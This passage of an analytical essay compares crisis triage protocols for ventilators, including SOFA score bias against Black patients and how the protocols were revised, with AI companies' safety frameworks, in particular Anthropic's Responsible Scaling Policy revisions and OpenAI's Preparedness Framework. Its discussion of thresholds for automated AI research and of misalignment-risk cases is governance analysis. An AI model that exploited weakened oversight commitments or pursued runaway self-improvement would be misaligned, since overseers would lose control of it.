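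Persad worried that this kind of politics protects groups that can organize at the expense of people who don't know they are at risk. Nobody files a complaint for the unidentified patients who would die under a less efficient rule. Ne'eman and colleagues replied that the experts are not neutral either, because they share the medical profession's view of disability and often work for hospitals that want to limit their liability. Persad's concern is a reason to publish estimates of how many lives each rule would save, but it doesn't justify keeping outsiders away, since Alabama's experts had left a list of excluded disabilities in place for a decade.

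An AI company writes the safety framework it must follow and can rewrite it. Outsiders can read the published version and object if the company breaks it, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. The disability groups objected to the rule itself, and they could do so before any hospital had used it on a patient. If an AI company sets a capability threshold too high, which of the people a dangerous model could harm can object before the model exists, and who has to answer them?

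## Race and the scores used to rank patients

Disability advocates found Alabama's list of excluded conditions by reading the plan. A racial effect is harder to find this way because a protocol can rank Black patients lower without mentioning race. This can happen if the severity score overpredicts death among Black patients. Points for chronic illness can also lower their priority, even if the score is equally accurate for everyone, because some chronic illnesses are more common among Black Americans, partly as a result of poverty and discrimination. To detect either problem, researchers have to apply the protocol to patients' records and compare its rankings with who survived.

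### How old kidney damage lowers a patient's priority

Suppose two patients have equally severe pneumonia. One has healthy kidneys and a SOFA total of 7. The other has had kidney disease for years, and their creatinine level of 2.5 milligrams per deciliter adds two points, for a total of 9. They get those points even though their kidneys are no worse than they were a month ago.

Whether the two points matter depends on where a protocol divides its priority bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the bands in three widely imitated protocols, and *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) gives those for Massachusetts.

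| Protocol | Band for a SOFA total of 7 | Band for a SOFA total of 9 | Lower priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Second of four (6 to 8) | Third of four (9 to 11) | Yes |
| New York | Highest of three (0 to 7) | Second of three (8 to 11) | Yes |
| Maryland | Highest of four (0 to 8) | Second of four (9 to 11) | Yes |
| Massachusetts | Second of four (6 to 9) | Second of four (6 to 9) | No |

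If only one ventilator were left, the patient with kidney disease would lose it under three of the four protocols. Under the Massachusetts protocol, the raised creatinine makes no difference, but the kidney disease still might. From late April 2020, hospitals there added two points if the doctor did not expect the patient to live more than five years. Those points would move this patient from the highest priority group to the middle one. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) reports that an early version of the Pittsburgh model also gave points for end-stage kidney disease. A patient whose kidneys had failed could therefore lose priority twice for the same illness.

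Long-standing kidney disease may well reduce a patient's chance of surviving pneumonia, but SOFA is meant to measure how badly organs are failing now. A creatinine level of 2.5 earns two points whether it has been stable for years or was normal yesterday. Staff could correct this by scoring patients against their own baseline, as Arizona required for patients with disabilities, if they can find an earlier blood test.

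In the records that Miller and colleagues examined, Black patients had a history of kidney disease in 20.4% of their intensive care stays, compared with 11.9% for White patients. Creatinine also tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients whose kidneys work equally well.

### Predicted deaths and actual deaths

A score is well calibrated if the death rate it predicts matches the actual one. *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) tested SOFA on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, about a quarter of them Black and the rest White. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. The researchers calculated that the score bands in a popular protocol would have wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest priority group.

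Miller and colleagues used records of 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median SOFA score, so comparing scores alone would have revealed almost no problem. But in Pennsylvania's highest priority band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The Black patients were almost eight years younger on average, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the overprediction of Black patients' deaths remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. Of SOFA's six components, only the kidney score significantly overstated Black patients' risk of death, while the blood clotting score understated it.

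*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that SOFA overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group in two US databases, most notably among Black and Hispanic patients. Miller and colleagues used one of these databases, so the two results are not fully independent. More recently, *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* compared predictions with outcomes for patients on life support. In the main sample, SOFA predicted that 23.6% of Black patients would die, and 20.5% did. It predicted that 22.9% of White patients would die, and 25.9% did.

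These studies all found an error in the same direction. It amounts to a few percentage points, which would not change most patients' priority but could affect which of two patients near the edge of a band ranks higher.

### SOFA's accuracy for COVID-19

SOFA also poorly predicted which COVID-19 patients would survive on a ventilator, whatever their race. Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) describes Raschke and colleagues' study of 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia at 18 intensive care units in the southwestern United States, all of whom went on ventilators between March and August 2020. Nearly 60% died or went to hospice care.

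Raschke and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, lower than the 0.66 for age alone. Yet 20 of 26 US hospital triage policies in an earlier survey used SOFA.

According to ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation*, the researchers explained that SOFA was made for sepsis, while these patients mostly had one failing organ. More than 80% had three or four points for their lungs, and most had no more than one point for any other organ, so their scores were too similar to separate them well.

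*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a much better AUC of 0.883 for 320 COVID-19 patients at Henry Ford Hospital. However, only 111 of them were on ventilators, and a score can more easily sort a group that includes less sick patients. A triage team has to choose among patients who all need a ventilator, so the group that Raschke and colleagues studied is more relevant.

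A patient's score also depends on when staff take the readings. Wunsch and colleagues applied two protocols to 40,439 pre-pandemic intensive care admissions involving ventilators. For 18.6% of admissions, using the worst readings from the first day instead of the earliest ones changed the SOFA total by at least two points, as much as the kidney disease did in the example.

The protocols also differed in which patients they ranked lowest. New York's protocol placed 8.9% of admissions in its lowest group and the early Pittsburgh model placed 4.3%, but only 1.6% of admissions were in both groups. Of the patients the Pittsburgh model ranked lowest, 56% survived to leave the hospital.

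### Boston, Miami and Rochester

A full protocol groups SOFA scores into bands, adds points for other illness and breaks ties, so an error in the score may grow or disappear in the final ranking. Three research groups tested full protocols on pandemic patients, and each reached a different conclusion about race.

In April and May 2020, staff at six Boston-area hospitals scored intensive care patients in case the Massachusetts protocol came into force. The hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to avoid using it. Riviello and colleagues later analyzed the scores of 498 patients and found that 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 others (8.1%). The score predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, so miscalibration does not seem to explain the difference. The Black patients were more likely to have COVID-19 and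 were sicker overall, counting both acute and chronic illness.

The researchers then simulated a shortage among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone denied one would die. In a shortage of 140 ventilators, rationing added 18 deaths among the 41 Black patients (43.9%) and 58 among the 203 other patients (28.6%). In a shortage of 30, it added two deaths among Black patients (4.9%) and six among the others (3.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

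Even the main result is fragile, because the difference in priority would not have been statistically significant if one of the 12 Black patients in the lowest group had ranked higher.

Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, found no such difference among 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals. By each patient's worst score, 7.7% of both Black and White patients fell into the lowest priority group. Points for chronic illness lowered the priority of 16% of each group. The Miami policy scored patients much as the Massachusetts policy did, so its wording probably does not explain the different result. But the Miami sample was larger and included patients on ordinary COVID-19 wards, while the Boston patients were all in intensive care.

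Equal priority does not prove that the Miami policy was fair. Gershengorn and colleagues compared patients' rankings but did not check them against who survived, so they could not have detected the overprediction that Ashana and Miller found.

The simulation from Rochester, New York, that showed how many lives age-based ranking could save produced the opposite of the Boston result. The table shows lives saved per thousand patients in each group, compared with a lottery, when there is one bed for every two patients. The figures come from *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*.

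| Protocol | Black patients | Hispanic patients | White patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| Colorado (SOFA, chronic illness and age) | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 26.3 |
| SOFA without bands | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Maryland (SOFA in four bands and severe chronic illness) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

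Every protocol saved more lives than a lottery in all three groups. New York's treated the groups most equally, but under several less equal protocols Black and Hispanic patients would have done much better and White patients only slightly worse. The researchers call New York's result "levelling down" because its equality comes mainly from withholding benefits from the groups that stood to gain most.

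### Why the results differ

The patients in Rochester and Boston differed. Black patients in Rochester were on average 56 years old and White patients 64, so ranking by age strongly favored Black patients. In Boston the median ages were 68 and 69. Black patients in Rochester also had slightly lower SOFA scores than White patients when they went on a ventilator. The researchers suspect this reflects where people sought care, because the area has two major hospital systems and Black and Hispanic patients in worse social circumstances may more often have gone to the one outside the study.

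New York's protocol groups SOFA totals into bands so wide that 0 and 7 count as equal. This can hide small racial differences in scores, but it also discards information that could save lives. In the Rochester simulation, using the same score without bands saved about three more lives per thousand patients.

The severity of the assumed shortage may matter most, because the choice of protocol has little effect when nearly everyone gets a ventilator. When the Rochester researchers increased supply from one bed for every two patients to nine for every ten, the advantage of age bands over a lottery fell from 29 lives per thousand to five. In the Boston simulation, the racial gap in deaths was large only in the severe shortage scenario.

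Few simulations test what happens when staff reassess patients and withdraw ventilators. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does so for 674 patients at one hospital system in spring 2020. In the simulation, about 164 patients lost or never received a ventilator over 15 days under the state's 2015 guidelines, nearly all of them at reassessment. Of these patients, 44.4% had survived in reality, compared with 34.8% of the patients who would have received the reallocated ventilators. This is the opposite of what the guidelines intended, since they were meant to save the most lives, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

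Walsh and colleagues did not find that the guidelines worsened racial disparities, but this is weak reassurance because the records lacked race for about a third of the patients. Walsh and colleagues also cite one case from that spring in which clinicians rationed a ventilator under the guidelines, although the state had not invoked them.

### Repairs and their cost in lives

Removing creatinine from SOFA is the most direct fix for the patient with old kidney disease. Ashana and colleagues found that this made the score's errors less unequal by race. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 for the same reason. The abstract of the Ashana study does not estimate lives lost or saved, and some could be lost, since a sudden rise in creatinine is a danger sign. Scoring creatinine against the patient's own baseline would still capture such a rise.

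Adding age also narrows the gap. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, it lowered the predicted death rate for Black patients from 23.6% to 22.7%, closer to the actual 20.5%, and raised it for White patients from 22.9% to 24.6%, closer to the actual 25.9%. Age-based ranking also saved the most lives in Rochester. But it shifts the burden to older people of every race, and its legality is uncertain.

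Dropping points for chronic illness appears to cause few additional deaths, if any. In Rochester, the New York protocol, which doesn't score chronic illness, saved about five more lives per thousand than the Maryland protocol, which does, although their SOFA bands also differ. It is less certain that dropping the points would reduce racial disparities. Critics in Massachusetts had blamed the chronic illness score, but in Boston only the combined score differed significantly by race, not the chronic illness score or SOFA alone. In Miami, removing the points would have had little effect on differences between Black and White patients.

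Pittsburgh's correction for disadvantaged neighborhoods leaves the severity score alone and adjusts the final ranking instead. A one-point correction would exactly cancel the patient's one-point disadvantage from kidney disease in the Pennsylvania example, but only if that patient lives in a qualifying neighborhood. A neighbor with healthy kidneys would get the same help. In Boston, patients from socially vulnerable areas did not rank significantly lower without a correction, so it would have given them an advantage rather than removed a measured disadvantage. Its supporters could answer that these patients had already suffered from unequal health before they reached the hospital.

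Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how many more or fewer patients would die under this correction. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that could provide one. It covers 2,365 patients and eight strategies, including a lottery, first come, first served, and a version of Pittsburgh's policy with a one-point correction for neighborhood disadvantage. The team has run each strategy 10,000 times but has left the results for a later paper.

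A lottery gives everyone the same chance, which is why Bagenstos thought it fairer than ranking by survival. It is also the repair that most clearly increases deaths. In the milder Boston shortage, a lottery led to 23 additional deaths among 244 patients, compared with eight under the state's score. In the severe shortage it led to 88, compared with 76, although that difference could be due to chance. Riviello and colleagues found no consistent benefit for any racial group. In the Rochester simulation, all three groups did worse under a lottery than under any of the protocols.

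The New York City simulation is a partial exception. About 41% of all its patients had survived, so taking ventilators away at random might have done no worse than the guidelines, which took them from patients with a 44.4% survival rate. Walsh and colleagues tried to improve the rule by dividing the lowest priority group by current SOFA score. The survival rate among patients who lost ventilators fell to 25.3%, though about 24 more patients lost them. Fixing a bad ranking may therefore be better than abandoning ranking.

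Lotteries make more sense for breaking ties. New York's guidelines use one when no medical evidence distinguishes patients. According to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, the state rejected first come, first served as a tiebreaker because it penalizes disadvantaged people.

A better score may eventually make some of these repairs unnecessary. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested an updated version of SOFA and found similar calibration across racial groups. But 14.3% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity. Their death rate was nearly twice that of the whole sample, and the new score underpredicted their deaths. If many of them belong to one group, the finding of similar calibration could be misleading.

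Professional guidance does not yet offer an agreed fix. For *Society of Critical Care Medicine Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care* (Nates, Jayaprakash and colleagues, 2026), a 21-member panel reviewed the evidence on triage. The panel made only one recommendation, which was conditional, and issued five statements of "no recommendation" because the evidence was too limited.

### Testing a rule before using it

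Researchers could have found much of this before the pandemic, because showing that scores overpredict death among Black patients does not require data from a new virus. New York published its guidelines in 2015, and Miller, Wunsch and their colleagues tested that protocol on records from 2014 and 2015. Wunsch and colleagues did their analysis in spring 2020, while hospitals were adopting triage protocols.

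Nobody could have found SOFA's weakness in COVID-19 pneumonia before there were COVID-19 patients, but hospitals could have looked for it before they rationed anything. Two hospital systems learned how their protocols would rank people without a long research program. The Boston hospitals began scoring patients six days after Massachusetts published its guidelines, and in Miami, nine medical students collected the data.

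Records from before rationing are also the best for this purpose because everyone in them who needed a ventilator got one, so researchers can see whether patients the protocol would have turned away survived. Once a hospital starts refusing ventilators, nobody can observe how the patients it turns away would have done with treatment. The remaining weakness is the assumption that everyone refused a ventilator would die. Walsh and colleagues' 2026 design also includes scenarios in which only 70% or 90% of the patients who survived would have died without one.

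AI companies also use test scores in place of something they cannot measure directly, such as whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Hospitals could check SOFA scores against thousands of deaths, but no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks exists, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the test. Companies must therefore rely on controlled trials, whose results have so far been ambiguous. They can still look for the error that SOFA's critics found, an average that is wrong for a particular group. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent, for example, judged it more useful to people with laboratory experience than to those with less. A company that reports only the average effect on all users may miss the people the model helps most.

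## Changing or withdrawing a rule before it applies

Massachusetts changed how its triage protocol counted chronic illness in April 2020, before any hospital had refused a patient a ventilator under it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause without having held back a model under it. Both presented the new text as a revision, so outsiders need a way to tell whether a rule has been improved or abandoned.

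### Correcting, weakening and abandoning

Correcting a rule means changing it to serve its original purpose better. Weakening a rule keeps the if-then form but makes the trigger harder to reach or the response smaller. Abandoning a rule removes the promised response, so no one can break the rule afterward.

Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by more than 10 percentage points. If it then finds that its test counted trained laboratory workers as novices and excludes them, it has made a correction, whether the score rises or falls. If a model scores 12 points and the company raises the limit to 20, it has weakened the rule. If it promises only to publish the score and no longer to hold the model back, it has abandoned the rule, even though publishing may be useful.

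Real revisions usually mix these, and whoever makes them will describe them all as improvements. Five questions help to separate them:

- Does the new rule demand more or less than the old one?
- How close was the trigger when the change came?
- Did the rule's owner announce the change and explain it?
- Did something equally strong replace whatever was removed?
- Would people have accepted the stated reason when the rule was written?

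The question about timing is the easiest to misuse. People learn most about a rule as its trigger approaches, which is also when they most want to escape it, so a late change is suspicious but doesn't prove bad faith. The question about reasons is more informative. A discovery that nobody could have made earlier is a good reason to change a rule, but the ordinary burden of compliance is a poor one because everyone could foresee it.

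### Massachusetts, the UK and Ontario

The guidelines that the Massachusetts health department published on April 7, 2020 lowered the priority of patients with certain chronic conditions. Critics objected that many of these conditions were more common among Black and Latino residents and people with disabilities. On April 20 the department replaced the list of conditions with a judgment about how long the patient was likely to live. The Boston hospitals that Riviello and colleagues studied had begun scoring patients about a week earlier, so the guidelines were close to being triggered.

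This was still a correction, because the department published the new version, kept a working protocol in place throughout, and acted on an objection that the original planners could hardly have called illegitimate. But it was incomplete. Doctors still had to predict five-year survival, which can put patients at much of the same disadvantage as a list of diseases.

In the UK, doctors advising the National Health Service (NHS) drafted a national scoring tool for intensive care in March 2020, when planners feared that demand would far exceed the number of beds. In April, the Financial Times reported that the draft gave points for age, frailty and other illness, and that a patient with more than eight points would probably not go to intensive care. Someone aged 71 to 75 would have received four points for age alone. The first wave did not overwhelm intensive care nationally, and the NHS never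 issued the tool.

Officials broke no promise by dropping the tool, because it was only a draft. But nothing equally specific replaced it, and in January 2021 English hospitals had more COVID-19 patients on ventilators than at the first peak. If officials dropped the tool because the shortage had not arrived, that was a weak reason, since the tool was meant for a future shortage.

The UK had not settled who would decide, either. Simon Stevens, who ran NHS England in 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2023 that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had wanted the final say over who should live or die if hospitals were overwhelmed. Stevens had wanted to discourage the idea that a single minister should make such decisions.

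On March 20, 2020, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a guideline telling hospitals to use a frailty scale to assess adults admitted with COVID-19. Disability groups objected that the scale would rate people as frail if they needed daily help because of a learning disability or autism, although needing such help is a poor predictor of whether they would survive. Within a week, NICE amended the guideline to say that staff should not use the scale for people with these conditions. The public could not get the national scoring tool corrected in this way, because hardly anyone outside the NHS had seen it.

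Ontario, Canada, circulated a triage protocol to its hospitals in late March 2020 without publishing it. Disability groups obtained a copy and objected to its use of the same frailty scale, among other things. The province withdrew the protocol that autumn. In January 2021 hospitals received a new one, based on patients' risk of dying within 12 months, and it also leaked. Ontario never activated either version, even in spring 2021, when its intensive care units were fuller than ever and it was moving many patients between hospitals.

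A 12-month horizon is easier to defend than a frailty score, so the second protocol was probably a correction. But hospitals had no current provincial protocol for some months in between, and the government did not publicly endorse either version. People who might have lost a ventilator under the protocol had to argue from leaked copies and could not be sure which version applied.

### What version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed

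Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, does not include that language. The table draws on the comparison by Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
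|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot put the required safeguards in place | It pauses development and deployment | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model can compress two years of past AI progress into one |
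| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels beyond current capabilities | Set out for the next level only |
| Safety goals | Part of the required standards | A public roadmap of goals that are not binding |

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Many of the stricter requirements moved into the second group. At high capability levels, for example, the policy recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation if other developers don't.

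Two new documents partly fill the gap. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must also use the report to compare itself with those rivals and describe what it did to seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report.

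The old commitment always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

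Even so, version 3.0 made weaker future safeguards the default. Anthropic will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Previously, the default was strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals had weaker ones.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defense

Anthropic gave three reasons and said the problem was their combination: its thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

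The company also credited the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers against biological misuse, encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, and helping to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller defense in a personal capacity. He thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible for a given burden on the business, because a company will eventually turn against rules that demand a great deal for modest benefits. In his experience, the old policy worked when it set an ambitious but achievable target. Making models resist jailbreaks on biological weapons required help from many teams with other priorities, and they gave it because of the policy.

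The higher levels had the opposite effect. People at Anthropic understood them to require protection against theft by states, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. This created the pressure he had described to conclude that models were below the threshold, and it distracted from reducing the risk as much as possible. He also feared that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

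He did not rule out a unilateral pause, and said he had written privately about when one might be right. He objected to promising one in advance, because so much would depend on politics and on what evidence could persuade others. He considered waiting until Anthropic had to use its escape clause, and admitted this would not obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act sooner, partly because teams could not plan around both achievable goals and a standard they thought impossible.

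Karnofsky's best argument is the one about distorted incentives, which applies to any rule whose owner also decides whether the trigger has been met. But an independent judge would also deal with that problem, while leaving the promised response in place. Later events have weakened his argument about looking alarmist. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and Anthropic delayed its own in November, and investors seemed untroubled. Those delays lasted weeks, however, and he was worried about one that might last years.

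### The dispute over whether the promise was binding

Critics objected that Anthropic staff had presented the policy as a promise. Employees had told one commenter to hold Anthropic to it, and the commenter said employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The commenter had been asking whether Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer assurance that it would not push AI capabilities forward. Another critic said people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause.

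Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, because a completely new kind of policy rarely survives in its first form. He accepted that some people had probably been misled, and wished the original policy had not sounded so much like a unilateral commitment. But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He also pointed out that his earlier writing had described company policies mainly as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses.

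That is a fair defense of his own consistency but a weaker defense of the company, because outsiders normally learn what a policy means from its text and from the staff who explain it. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and had failed to correct that impression.

A deeper objection is that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause at Anthropic always depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea. A defender of the policy answered that its conditions for pausing were clear, and that whether it might later be amended was a separate issue.

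Both points are partly right. Legislatures can repeal laws, and people still treat laws as binding while they last. But repeal is usually slow and public, which gives opponents time to organize. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. A notice period of even three months would have given critics a chance to object while the old promise still applied, with no obvious drawback.

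Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change but later became more positive. They thought that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They thought using the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to understate the extra risk, and they preferred the third option. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they saw less loss in the change than other critics did.

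Anthropic was open about the change, publishing its reasons and keeping the old versions online. But the roadmap is a poor replacement for the old rule, because missing a goal brings Anthropic some embarrassment but no requirement to stop.

The trigger was also fairly close. On February 10, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 removed that threshold. The immediate effect was small, because crossing it would mainly have required Anthropic to write a detailed case that misalignment risks were under control, and it had just published a similar report for Opus 4.6 voluntarily. Removing the promise to stop at the next threshold up mattered more.

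Of the reasons for the change, the ambiguity of the tests was a real discovery, but competition was already known. The first version of the policy had a clause about reckless rivals, and Karnofsky wrote about the problem in 2024. In 2023, people would have accepted competition as a reason to make a promise conditional, but they would accept it much less readily as a reason to later remove a promise that sounded unconditional. Anthropic therefore abandoned its commitment to pause rather than correcting it, though it did correct other parts of the policy, including its reporting on models that it uses only internally.

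### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that the company could still pause even when the policy did not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

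Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is apparently still current. It promises a delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The policy makes no promise for the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most likely case if, as Amodei has said, leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

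"Highly capable" here means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is to double the rate of AI progress, provided that the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

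Version 3.4 narrowed this trigger. It no longer counts cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic made the change because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a reasonable reading of the original purpose, but the timing was awkward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, a week after the change, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

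In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company said it had based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

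This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Anthropic made a declaration based on a forecast, which a company facing an automatic pause would have had strong reasons to avoid. But the new policy may not be the reason for the declaration, since a company selling shares also has to tell investors about important risks. According to Williams and Freund, the threshold in version 3.0 was essentially the higher of the two Anthropic had used before. So less than nine months after removing its commitment to pause, Anthropic reached roughly the point where people had expected that commitment to be hardest to keep.

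The current policy requires much less at that point. Anthropic must pursue its roadmap goals, such as keeping and analyzing logs of all its critical AI development work, and get an outside review if it removes important information from a public Risk Report. Its six-week delay to training was voluntary.

Anthropic has met some of the goals in its roadmap, and the roadmap may have helped. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027, but it met the goal in October 2026. Because Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, the early finish could mean that people worked harder because of the roadmap or that the goal was easier than it looked.

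### OpenAI's rival clause and its unfinished rewrite

A clause that OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's.

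The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, a second source adds less harm. The public acknowledgment also makes the clause better than a silent exception, because critics will know when OpenAI has used it. But if OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 2, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 3. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

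The clause weakened the framework, but OpenAI added it openly and gave a reason that readers could judge at the time. It did so three months before it first treated a model as High in biology, so the trigger was near, but OpenAI had not yet announced that any model had reached it.

If a safety standard is vague, a company can do less by reinterpreting it, without the public revision that a precise standard would require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, praised the clearer structure of the 2025 version but found that it said almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. It concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. Critics accused OpenAI of this kind of reinterpretation with GPT-5.3-Codex.

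On August 18, 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one, covers training as well as deployment, and better reflects what future models can do. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when these thresholds were still hypothetical.

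No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the safeguards the company currently uses for research, internal use and public release. That is much of what the rewrite was supposed to bring together, but the document does not replace the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May does not replace it either. That document explains how the company meets new laws in California and Europe, and names the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

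OpenAI was right to keep the old rule in force while it works on the new one, because this avoids the kind of gap Ontario's hospitals faced when they spent months without a current protocol. The rewrite could be a correction, since the break-in at Hugging Face exposed dangers during training and testing that the 2025 text handled poorly. That depends largely on what happens to the promise to halt development at Critical. If OpenAI specifies when the halt begins and what ends it, the promise will be stronger than it was for Astra. If OpenAI replaces the halt with monitoring and alignment work, it will have made the same kind of change as Anthropic, and done so after a model had already reached the threshold.

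## Legal force: who is protected and who can be penalised

California now requires large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the wording of OpenAI's next framework matters more than it would have in 2025. Hospital staff have nearly the opposite legal problem, because a doctor who follows a triage protocol may need protection from being sued for it.

The law can protect people who follow a conditional rule, penalize people who break it, or do neither. If it does neither, ordinary law still applies, including malpractice law for doctors.

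| Legal position | Example | Safest choice for whoever must act |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rule is protected | Arizona doctors relying on a state-approved triage protocol | Follow the protocol |
| Breaking the rule is penalized | Large AI companies in California | Keep the promise, or write one that is hard to break |
| Neither | Doctors in most states during the pandemic | Carry on as usual and ration quietly |

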